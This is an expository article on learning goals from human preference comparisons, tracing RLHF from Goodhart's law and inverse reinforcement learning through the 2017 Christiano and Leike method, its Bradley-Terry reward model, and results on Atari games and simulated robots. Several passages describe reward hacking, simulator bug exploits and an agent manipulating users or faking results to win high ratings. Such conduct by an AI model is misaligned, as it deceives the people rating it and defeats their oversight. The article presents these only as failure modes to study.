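# Learning from human preferences and feedback to align agents with user intentions

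## Why not simply write the goal down?

Learning from human preferences is a way to train software on goals that are hard to write as a formula. People judge what the software does, often by picking the better of two attempts, and those judgments take the place of a written goal. The method grew out of research on robots and simple games. Today it is best known as a step in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

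Even ordinary tasks can have goals that are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. Anyone can tell a clean table from a dirty one. But to train the robot in the usual way, an engineer has to supply a formula that turns its sensor readings into a score, and it is not clear what that formula would be. Suppose the score goes up as the camera sees fewer objects on the table. The robot could then get full marks by sweeping the plates onto the floor or throwing a cloth over the camera. The engineer can add penalties for broken plates and a dark image, but each penalty only covers a failure that somebody thought of.

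The robot is an *agent*, a system that observes an environment and chooses actions. At each time step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and responds with an action $a_t$, such as a movement of the arm. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, nowadays usually a neural network. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the agent also receives a number at each step, the *reward* $r_t$, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the quantity to maximize is the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The whole sequence of observations and actions is a *trajectory*. A short part of it, $((o_0,a_0),\dots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1}))$, is a *trajectory segment*, or clip.

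In this scheme, the reward has to fully specify the task. That works well for games, where a score or a win can serve as the reward, and this is one reason researchers like them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that tasks like answering emails or running a business have no such built-in reward.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

When people cannot compute what they want, they tend to compute something close to it, called a *proxy*. Proxies are common in machine learning. For instance, developers of translation systems have long measured quality with BLEU, an automatic score. Leike and colleagues call BLEU a poor proxy for actual performance and say that optimizing it directly produces degenerate results.

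This general pattern is called Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates it with user ratings. Suppose a company wants its agent to benefit society in the long term, which is very hard to measure, and rewards it for user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure. The two may go together well enough over the range of behavior seen so far, since people mostly give high ratings to things that help them. But RL searches for whatever behavior brings in the highest ratings, which can turn out to be keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving top marks. Ratings then keep rising after the benefit has stopped, because the agent no longer behaves in the ways for which the two were correlated.

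This example should worry anyone who hopes to replace formulas with human judgment, because a rating is a human judgment. People's approval is also a proxy for what is good for them, so Goodhart's law still applies. The case for using approval is that it is often a much better proxy than a formula over sensor readings.

Engineers also face a trade-off that pushes them toward worse proxies. The most faithful reward for the table robot might be 1 when the table is clean and 0 at all other times. But an agent that starts by acting at random will almost never receive the 1, so it has nothing to learn from. The standard remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as touching the sponge. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that shaping often makes the reward more open to spurious correlations,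 so that the agent is rewarded for things that usually accompany success but have no value of their own. The extreme result is *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets high reward by exploiting faults in how the reward is determined. The survey's examples include agents that leave a game early to avoid losing points.

### Three places a training signal can come from

A *training signal* is any information that shows a learner which behavior is better, such as labels, rewards or judgments. In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where that signal can come from, and give an example of each kind for both supervised learning (learning from labeled examples) and RL.

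| | Algorithmic | Human | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

An algorithmic signal exists when a program can check the result or generate correct examples. Go is the standard example, because a program can easily score the game even though playing it well is very hard. A human signal exists when a person can demonstrate the task or judge how well it went. The table robot is one example, and driving well is another, since it involves more than a traffic code covers.

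The last column contains tasks that a single person can neither do nor take in well enough to judge how an agent did, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. To choose between two designs for a public transit system, one could train an AI to imitate what people say about such designs, but people's judgments may be far from the best available. One could instead train it to predict how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues saw no general method for these tasks and proposed one, iterated amplification, which trains an agent on the output of a person who works with copies of that same agent.

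### The agent alignment problem

Leike and colleagues state the difficulty more generally as the *agent alignment problem* of how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Formally, they keep the agent, the environment, the observations and the actions, but replace the reward function with a channel through which the user can communicate with the agent. They leave open what the user communicates, which could be demonstrations, scores, preferences or even an explicit objective. A solution is any policy that behaves as the user intends. The environment alone does not determine which policy that is, since two users might want opposite things from the same robot in the same kitchen.

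"Intentions" here means what the user wants from the task, much of which the user understands only implicitly. This includes things nobody would think to mention, such as that the robot should not disable its off switch or cause damage unrelated to the table. Intentions also distinguish a brilliant solution from a cheat. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played the now-famous move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favor. Other agents have scored highly by exploiting bugs in a simulator. Both strategies are surprising, so a rule against surprises could not exclude the bug exploits and still allow move 37. The difference is that AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win at Go, while nobody wanted the other agents to exploit bugs.

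The definition is deliberately narrow, covering only one agent and one user. Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to trade off the preferences of several people, and when an agent ought to disobey. They grant that these questions matter but treat them as separate from the technical problem. The difficulty of the technical problem depends on the job. A single robot arm can do less harm than an agent with a web browser, and an agent that picks music has fewer ways to cause damage than one that cleans a room.

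### Showing the agent what to do

If a goal is hard to describe, a person can demonstrate it instead. In *imitation learning*, a person performs the task and the agent learns to copy them. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, trains the agent on recorded situations, using the person's action in each one as the correct answer.

Imitating demonstrations is a sensible choice for many tasks, but it has limits. A robot with many joints and an inhuman body may be too hard for anyone to control well enough to give a demonstration. Demonstrators usually have to be experts, whereas non-experts can often judge a performance. Much of an expert's skill is also in their thinking, which their actions barely reveal. For example, an engineer may solve a problem by analogy with another field, but a record of keystrokes won't contain the analogy. Even a perfect imitator can surpass its demonstrator only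 in speed and consistency, whereas an agent trained on feedback isn't limited by its trainers' own ability. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people trained an agent purely by rating its actions, then tried the task themselves and did worse than the agent.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer the purpose behind a demonstration. An RL algorithm takes a reward function and produces behavior, whereas IRL takes behavior and produces a reward function that would explain it. An agent can then train on that reward. If this worked reliably, the agent could outperform the person it learned from, but behavior alone does not identify the reward. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every policy equally good. More plausible reward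 functions can also fit the same behavior. Someone who wipes the table every evening may care about a clean table, enjoy wiping, or want to please a housemate, and a robot that finds the table already clean should act differently in each case.

Human error makes this worse. A person who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and be doing it well. To choose between these readings, an algorithm needs a theory of how people fall short of their goals. Leike and colleagues cite results in both directions: if the person is fully rational and the agent can set them a designed sequence of tasks, the reward becomes identifiable, and some weaker assumptions also suffice, but in full generality the problem is impossible to solve. So IRL is about as good as its model of human mistakes. Comparisons need such a model as well, though they do get rid of the crudest false answer,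 since a reward of zero everywhere cannot account for a person who keeps preferring one clip to another. (Some slack remains. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length.)

A more practical objection to IRL is that demonstrating a wish is a slow way to express it. Leike and colleagues give the example of a person who wants coffee every morning at eight. Saying so is much easier than making the coffee several days in a row while a robot watches.

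*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, addresses this by giving the user a reason to teach the agent. It describes a game in which both try to maximize the user's reward. They start with the same prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards, but only the user sees the actual reward. The user's best move may therefore be an inefficient action that gives the agent information about the reward. Leike and colleagues object that somebody still has to specify the prior, which is now the hard part, and that nobody can prescribe how a real user will play. They add that users who could observe their own reward function could simply give it to the agent, and that the problem exists because users can't observe it. Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 method as a special case of this game, in which the human can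 only state preferences.

### Earlier attempts to learn from judgments

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) ranks these methods by how much they require from the user. Ordinary RL requires the most, a reward for every possible state. IRL requires a demonstration of a solution. The next method requires the user to correct and improve something the agent has done, and the least demanding requires the user only to say which of two attempts is better. Several groups had been working on methods that require little from the user for years before 2017.

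Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. The program uses these key presses to learn a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's reaction to action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent does not add up future feedback, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the consequences before pressing the key. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Programs that searched directly for good policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to do so.

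TAMER simplifies learning by leaving *credit assignment*, the work of figuring out which earlier actions caused an outcome, to the trainer. As a result, the agent is unlikely to find a long-range plan whose value the trainer doesn't already see. TAMER's tasks were also small enough for an agent to learn quickly. An Atari game can take thousands of hours of play, which is too long for a person to keep watching and pressing a key to give feedback.

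Other researchers replaced ratings with comparisons. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups, one of them Riad Akrour's, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. It infers the goal from judgments such as which of two behaviors is better, instead of from numerical rewards. The 2017 work drew on two methods of this kind from 2012. One of them, described in Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short clips because they are manageable to judge. In most of the tasks, the clips were ten time steps long. Both clips in a pair had to start from the same state, which requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. The learner looked for a hidden target policy and did no reinforcement learning on a reward. The "expert" that compared the clips was a program, not a person.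 It already had a good hand-designed policy and preferred, with some noise, the clip closer to what that policy would have done. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions about the judge are true, but they provide little evidence about how it works with human judges.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) started from swarm robotics, where an expert can neither demonstrate the behavior nor write a reward for the individual robot, because the goal exists only at the level of the swarm. The agent shows the expert a complete demonstration, and the expert ranks it against the best one so far. The agent then fits a utility $J(\mathbf{u}) = \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u} \rangle$, a weighted sum of features that measure the share of time the robot spent in each kind of sensor and motor state, and chooses the most useful next demonstration it can. About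 two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small benchmarks, one of them a simulated cancer treatment. But a weighted sum can represent only simple goals, and the expert had to watch every demonstration from start to finish.

The group's 2014 paper criticizes that last point because long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, so it includes a model of the user's mistakes. If the true difference in utility between two demonstrations is $z$, the user ranks them correctly whenever $|z|$ exceeds some threshold $\delta$. Below the threshold, the user prefers the first with probability $(\delta+z)/2\delta$, which is one half when the two are equally good. The system does not need to know $\delta$ in advance. With this addition, and still using a linear utility, the system solved small benchmark problems and programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, after a handful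 of interactions.

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they followed the same basic approach as the two Akrour papers, but they scaled it up. They replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network as the *reward model*, which learns from human feedback to predict how good a behavior is, and used a second deep network as the policy. People compared clips of one or two seconds, which no longer had to begin in the same state. The team estimated that it gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

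OpenAI and DeepMind produced that paper together, and each laboratory followed it with a work of its own in 2018. At OpenAI, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei addressed tasks beyond human scale, which an unaided person's comparisons cannot reach. At DeepMind, Leike and colleagues turned the 2017 method into a research program called *reward modeling*: learn a reward model from the user's feedback, then train an agent by RL to maximize it. They also proposed using agents trained this way to help people judge later ones. The name RLHF came later, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the 2017 paper, now often cited as a founding work of RLHF, used the older term "preference-based reinforcement learning".

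## How does an agent learn a goal from comparisons?

The 2017 method trains two neural networks together, a policy and a reward model. The reward model, written $\hat{r}$, takes an observation and an action and outputs a number rating how good that step was. Neither network starts with any information about the task, so all of it has to come from a person who watches pairs of clips and picks the better one.

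### Three processes side by side

Christiano and colleagues divided the work among three processes:

1. The agent acts. Its environment supplies no reward, so the reward model scores every step instead, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to collect higher scores.
2. A program cuts clips from the recorded behavior and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
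3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that its predictions match the person's answers so far.

The person reviews clips of the agent's recorded behavior, their answers are used to update the reward model, and the updated model scores the agent. These processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps practicing while the person reviews clips.

The processes overlap because the useful comparisons change during training. At first the table robot only waves its arm, and the reward model can learn little more from its clips than that reaching for a plate is better than hitting the wall. People can't compare stacking the plates with carrying them one by one until the robot can grip them. But a bad reward model at the start can send the agent in the wrong direction, so the system collected many comparisons early and fewer later. For simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons showed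 an untrained policy, and the rate of comparisons then fell gradually, halving by the two-millionth time step. For Atari games, the system collected 500 comparisons of untrained play and gave the reward model a round of training before the agent began to learn.

New answers keep changing the rewards while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy gradient methods, which other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards. These RL algorithms gradually shift the policy toward actions that have recently turned out well.

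### From choices to rewards

The person supplies choices and the reward model outputs numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The method uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and takes the probability that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ to be

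$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the first total is larger by $d$, the formula simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

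Suppose the reward model gives one clip of the table robot a total of 2 and another a total of 1. Then $d = 1$, and the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. To find out how good such predictions are, the method computes the *cross-entropy loss* over all the answers in its database:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \big[\, m \ln p + (1-m)\ln(1-p) \,\big].$$

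Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip of the pair, and $m$ records their actual answer. It is 1 if they picked the first clip, 0 if they picked the second and one half for a tie. The program discards "can't tell" answers. The loss is low when the reward model gave a high probability to the person's choice.

Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula, assuming a 10% chance that the person picks a clip at random. In the example, the probability that the person picks the first clip becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$. The loss is $-\ln 0.708 = 0.345$ if they pick the first clip and 1.231 if they pick the second. Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss, so a vote for the first clip raises the rewards of its steps and lowers those of the second clip's steps.

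The person never says which step made a clip better, so the reward model has to infer this by fitting many answers at once. If gripping a plate appears in many winning clips and few losing ones, a high reward for gripping fits the answers best. This is a form of credit assignment, although it only covers the second or two that a clip lasts.

The 10% assumption matters most when the reward model is confident and the person makes a mistake. Suppose the totals are 10 and 0, and the person hits the wrong key. Under the plain formula, that answer had a probability of about 0.000045, so the loss is 10, and it would keep growing with the gap. At this gap, one wrong answer shifts the reward model as much as about 22,000 correct answers to the same question, so it can badly distort the rewards. With the 10% assumption, no answer has a probability below 0.05. The loss is then about 3 and can hardly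 grow further, and 19 correct answers are enough to balance the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues justify the change by noting that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is.

Later tests suggest that they were right to worry. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained agents on *synthetic feedback*, meaning comparisons made by a program that knows the true reward. They built various human failings into the program. The two algorithms they tested, which both used the plain Bradley-Terry formula, often did poorly when the program gave wrong answers, for instance by flipping one in ten. Ties and skipped questions did not cause this harm. On a hard task with a four-legged walker, feedback with ties or skipped questions even worked better than feedback from an error-free program that always had to pick a side, which is a good reason to offer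 "tie" and "can't tell" buttons.

### Guarding against a bad fit

A neural network can fit a few hundred answers perfectly and still predict new ones poorly. The 2017 system therefore trained three reward models. Each learned from its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times and others not at all. The system rescaled the three outputs to a common range and averaged them, which reduced the effect of any quirk that only one model had picked up from its sample.

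For each network, the system also held out a fraction $1/e$ of the answers, about 37%, for testing, which is roughly the share that drawing with replacement leaves out anyway. If the loss on the held-out answers rose above 1.5 times the training loss, the network was memorizing its training answers, and the system strengthened a penalty on large network weights. If the ratio fell below 1.1, the system relaxed the penalty so that the network could learn more detail.

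The averaged rewards were then *normalized*, meaning they were shifted to an average of zero and scaled to a fixed spread. The shift is needed because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the overall level of the rewards. The spread is fixed because RL algorithms have settings, such as how fast to learn, that only work well for rewards of a certain size. Without a fixed spread, the policy might learn too quickly or too slowly just because the reward model had become more confident.

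The system also used the three networks to choose which pairs to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs for which the predictions varied most. If all three networks give the first clip a 90% chance of being preferred, the person's answer will probably improve them little. If they give it 10%, 50% and 90%, at least one prediction is far off, and the answer will help to show which.

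Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They say the system would ideally choose the query with the highest expected value of information, meaning how much the answer should improve the agent's later behavior. Variation between networks is a poor guide to that value because it can be highest for a strange clip of a kind that the agent will never produce again. Lee and colleagues list an alternative that needs only one network and selects pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half. But this method can't distinguish a real tie from a pair that the network has too little data to judge. The 2017 rule avoids pairs for which all three networks predict one half, because those predictions don't vary.

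### Why comparisons and not scores?

Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though scoring each clip, say from 1 to 10, would seem more informative. Raters comparing two clips don't have to keep a scale in mind for hours. With scores, a 6 given to the robot's first clumsy attempts may no longer mean the same once it can clear half the table.

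A choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that carries all the plates at once will usually finish sooner but will sometimes drop them all, and whether this is worth the risk depends on how much worse broken plates are than a slow job. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose the same option. If people prefer one clip to another 73% of the time, the model implies that its total reward is higher by 1, and if they prefer it 99% of the time, by 4.6. But a person usually sees each pair only once, so the reward model has to estimate these frequencies from answers about similar clips.

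Recent work estimates how strong a preference is from signals that take no extra effort to collect, such as response time, since quick answers often indicate strong preferences. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) sort comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to assign larger reward gaps between the two options when the choice was faster. They sort each rater's comparisons separately because some people are slower than others. In synthetic tests, the method matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data. The response times in those tests were simulated, so it remains to be seen how much real ones help. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and times in a single loss, designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the rewards.

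### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because it raises both totals by the same amount. If every episode lasts equally long, the constant doesn't change the best policy. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds, and then the constant can change it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and so learns to reach it quickly. If 2 is added to each reward, the agent gets +1 per step, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions predict the same answers to the comparisons, and normalizing the average reward to zero doesn't show which one is right.

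Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using fixed-length episodes for all their tasks, though they stated a different reason for doing so. When an episode ends because the robot fell over, the ending reveals something about the goal, and they wanted all such information to come from people. Knox and colleagues suspect that the constant is part of the reason fixed-length episodes became common in this field. In their experiments, summed rewards failed catastrophically on variable-length tasks until they added a workaround.

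Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what else about the reward function even infinitely many answers would leave undetermined, assuming that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. If people compare whole trajectories from start to finish, the reward function can still vary by *potential shaping*. This takes any function $\Phi$ of the agent's situation, or state, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they leave the best policy unchanged. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that, as long as the person can see everything that happens, such comparisons determine the best policy but not always the reward function.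 If people could compare clips of any length, even a clip against nothing, their answers would determine the reward of every step that can occur, including the constant.

These results depend on people making mistakes. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or gamble, with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the prize is 11, it should gamble, and if the prize is 9, it shouldn't. In both cases, a person who never errs prefers the winning clip to the safe one and the safe one to the losing one, so their answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors become rarer as the gap in value between two clips grows, so the size of the prize can be inferred from how often people err. But a person would choose the safe clip over the winning one only 17 times in a million if the prize is 11, and 123 times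 in a million if it is 9. Telling these rates apart would require asking the same question far more often than any project will. The prize is identifiable in theory, but that doesn't mean a few thousand answers are enough to identify it.

### Choices that fit no reward function

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a set of scores underlies the choices, which is a strong condition. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model requires that they prefer A to C by exactly 6 to 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences in a dataset only if the odds multiply in this way.

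*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. No set of scores for A, B and C can reproduce such a cycle. For example, someone might prefer a fast robot to a careful one, the careful one to a quiet one, and the quiet one to the fast one.

Training still produces a reward model when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimizing the loss finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The choice of which pairs to compare therefore affects which rewards are learned. If preferences do fit the model, different choices eventually lead to the same rewards, but some do so faster. Learning is faster when preferences are clear-cut and when the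 comparisons link all the options to one another.

One response is to drop the scores and learn directly how strongly people prefer one thing to another. The agent then looks for behavior that does well in comparisons against any alternative. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out that this goal can differ from maximizing average reward. For example, suppose one robot always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 4 six times out of ten and −10 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second robot would win about 57% of comparisons, even though it earns −1.6 on average. The two goals agree if people's choices really do reflect a reward function and the agent maximizes the estimated gap in reward instead of the probability of winning.

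### What are people judging?

All of this assumes that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards, which Knox and colleagues doubt. They describe one clip in which a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher total. Most people would surely pick the second, because they can see what is about to happen and who is driving well.

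Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest it can expect after first taking action $a$. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big].$$

Negative regret replaces summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the rest of the formula stays the same. A clip with only the best possible actions has zero regret, however unpleasant the situation. Regret also doesn't depend on luck. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high summed reward, but it still has regret because buying the ticket was a mistake.

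To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a simple game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the way. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices between pairs of clips from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin flip, which correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model clearly did better, but neither model predicted people very well.

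The rewards learned with both models led to near-optimal driving every time with about 180 choices or more, but the regret model's did so more often with about 90 or fewer. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the choices specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them. Regret also has a theoretical advantage, as Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices determine the best policies even if people never make mistakes and episodes vary in length. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) repeats this assessment and studies what can be identified when there are several objectives and each comparison has four possible answers. It proves that fitting a model to such answers always risks getting stuck on a solution that isn't the best one.

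Regret is hard to compute because the learner has to know the best possible behavior under a reward function it is still learning, so Knox and colleagues had to approximate regret. The regret model also assumes that people recognize the best action when they see it, which is least likely on the hard tasks where an agent's help would be most valuable.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how this can go wrong. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back in on the right, next to the treasure. They therefore prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that uses the regret model and knows the grid has no such shortcut will conclude that the person likes the left side for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy suggest judging a clip by its *bootstrapped return* instead,

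$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V(s_T)$ is how much reward the person *expects* after the clip ends, correctly or not. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ separately, so the mistaken belief ends up in $V$ and the reward function stays clean. They prove that this recovers the person's goals if people compare clips by the futures they imagine would follow. It also works if people simply add up rewards, because $V$ can then be zero everywhere.

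The delivery game is much better evidence that people look ahead than the 2017 experiments Marklund and Van Roy cite. They point out that the learned rewards in those experiments were high for behavior that usually leads to reward later. But Christiano and colleagues offered that observation to explain a result with synthetic feedback. That feedback came from a program that only added up the true rewards, so the observation can't show how people choose.

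Regret also causes a problem when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that data that depends on the reward function only through expected future reward, as regret does, may not determine a reward function that works under different conditions. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. Rewards of +10 for success and −10 for failure average zero, as do rewards of 0 for both, so regret is the same for both pairs. In a new kitchen where the action succeeds nine times out of ten, the first pair averages +8 and the second still averages 0. Summed reward doesn't have this problem, because people judging outcomes would show that they prefer success.

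Training can also change what people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to test whether they could get people to follow a given preference model. Training people to calculate either summed reward or regret clearly shifted their choices toward the model they were taught. When people had to apply the training to a new game, it worked only for summed reward, probably because regret was too tiring to calculate. Even so, untrained people followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed summed reward. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly toward summed reward, while asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the small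 effects are uncertain.

The 2017 experiments had already used such wording, whether or not it was meant to make raters follow the model. Their instructions told raters to pick the clip in which better things happen and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The Atari instructions also told raters not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions come close to describing summed reward, so the model may have suited those raters better than it suits people who just say which clip they like. The difference between preference models has mattered less for language models so far, because most training treats a whole answer as a single step, and the competing preference models are largely the same when there is only one step.

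## How well did it work in games and simulated robots?

Christiano and colleagues tested the 2017 method on eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. The robots are jointed bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and most have to run, hop or swim to the right. All fifteen tasks come with a reward function, but the team used it only to grade the results and never gave it to the agent. They also removed other clues about the goal, for example by blacking out the Atari score, which a reward model could have learned to read.

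Contractors made most of the comparisons. They got a short description of each task, and those who judged an Atari game played it for five minutes first. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The team compared training on human feedback with two baselines. The first was ordinary RL on the true reward, which shows how well the agent can do when it receives the reward at every step. The second was training on synthetic feedback from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. If synthetic feedback does worse than ordinary RL, the comparisons provide too little information about the goal. If human feedback does worse than synthetic feedback, the problem is the raters or the way they worked.

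### Simulated robots

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight robots, although training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, since the program that made the comparisons used only the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model shapes the reward by also rewarding whatever usually comes before success.

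Human raters clearly beat the program on the Ant, a four-legged robot that should walk to the right. Raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this bonus was cruder and helped less.

### Atari games

Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Agents trained on synthetic feedback matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert, they came near that level more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never did, though they still improved a lot and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

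Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because raters made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at uneven hours, so many labels could describe the same brief phase of training. The clearest failure was in Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the color of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are confusing in this game.

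In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human labels did better than one trained with RL on the true reward. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent driving at random rarely does, so agents learned little from either the true reward or synthetic feedback. Human raters also rewarded progress toward overtaking, which gave the agent more to learn from.

But this success reflects the RL algorithm as much as the raters. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) replaced the policy gradient algorithm with DQN, which learns to estimate the long-run value of each action. DQN scored about 1,600 in Enduro from synthetic comparisons alone, whereas the 2017 agent had scored 0. In BeamRider, however, the change lowered the score from about 10,000 to 3,000.

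### Behaviors without a reward function

The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function, so Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviors of this kind, giving the feedback themselves:

- Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg. This took 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
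- A car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It kept this up for much of the time but got confused when the background changed.

There was no score to check, so the evidence for these results is a set of videos.

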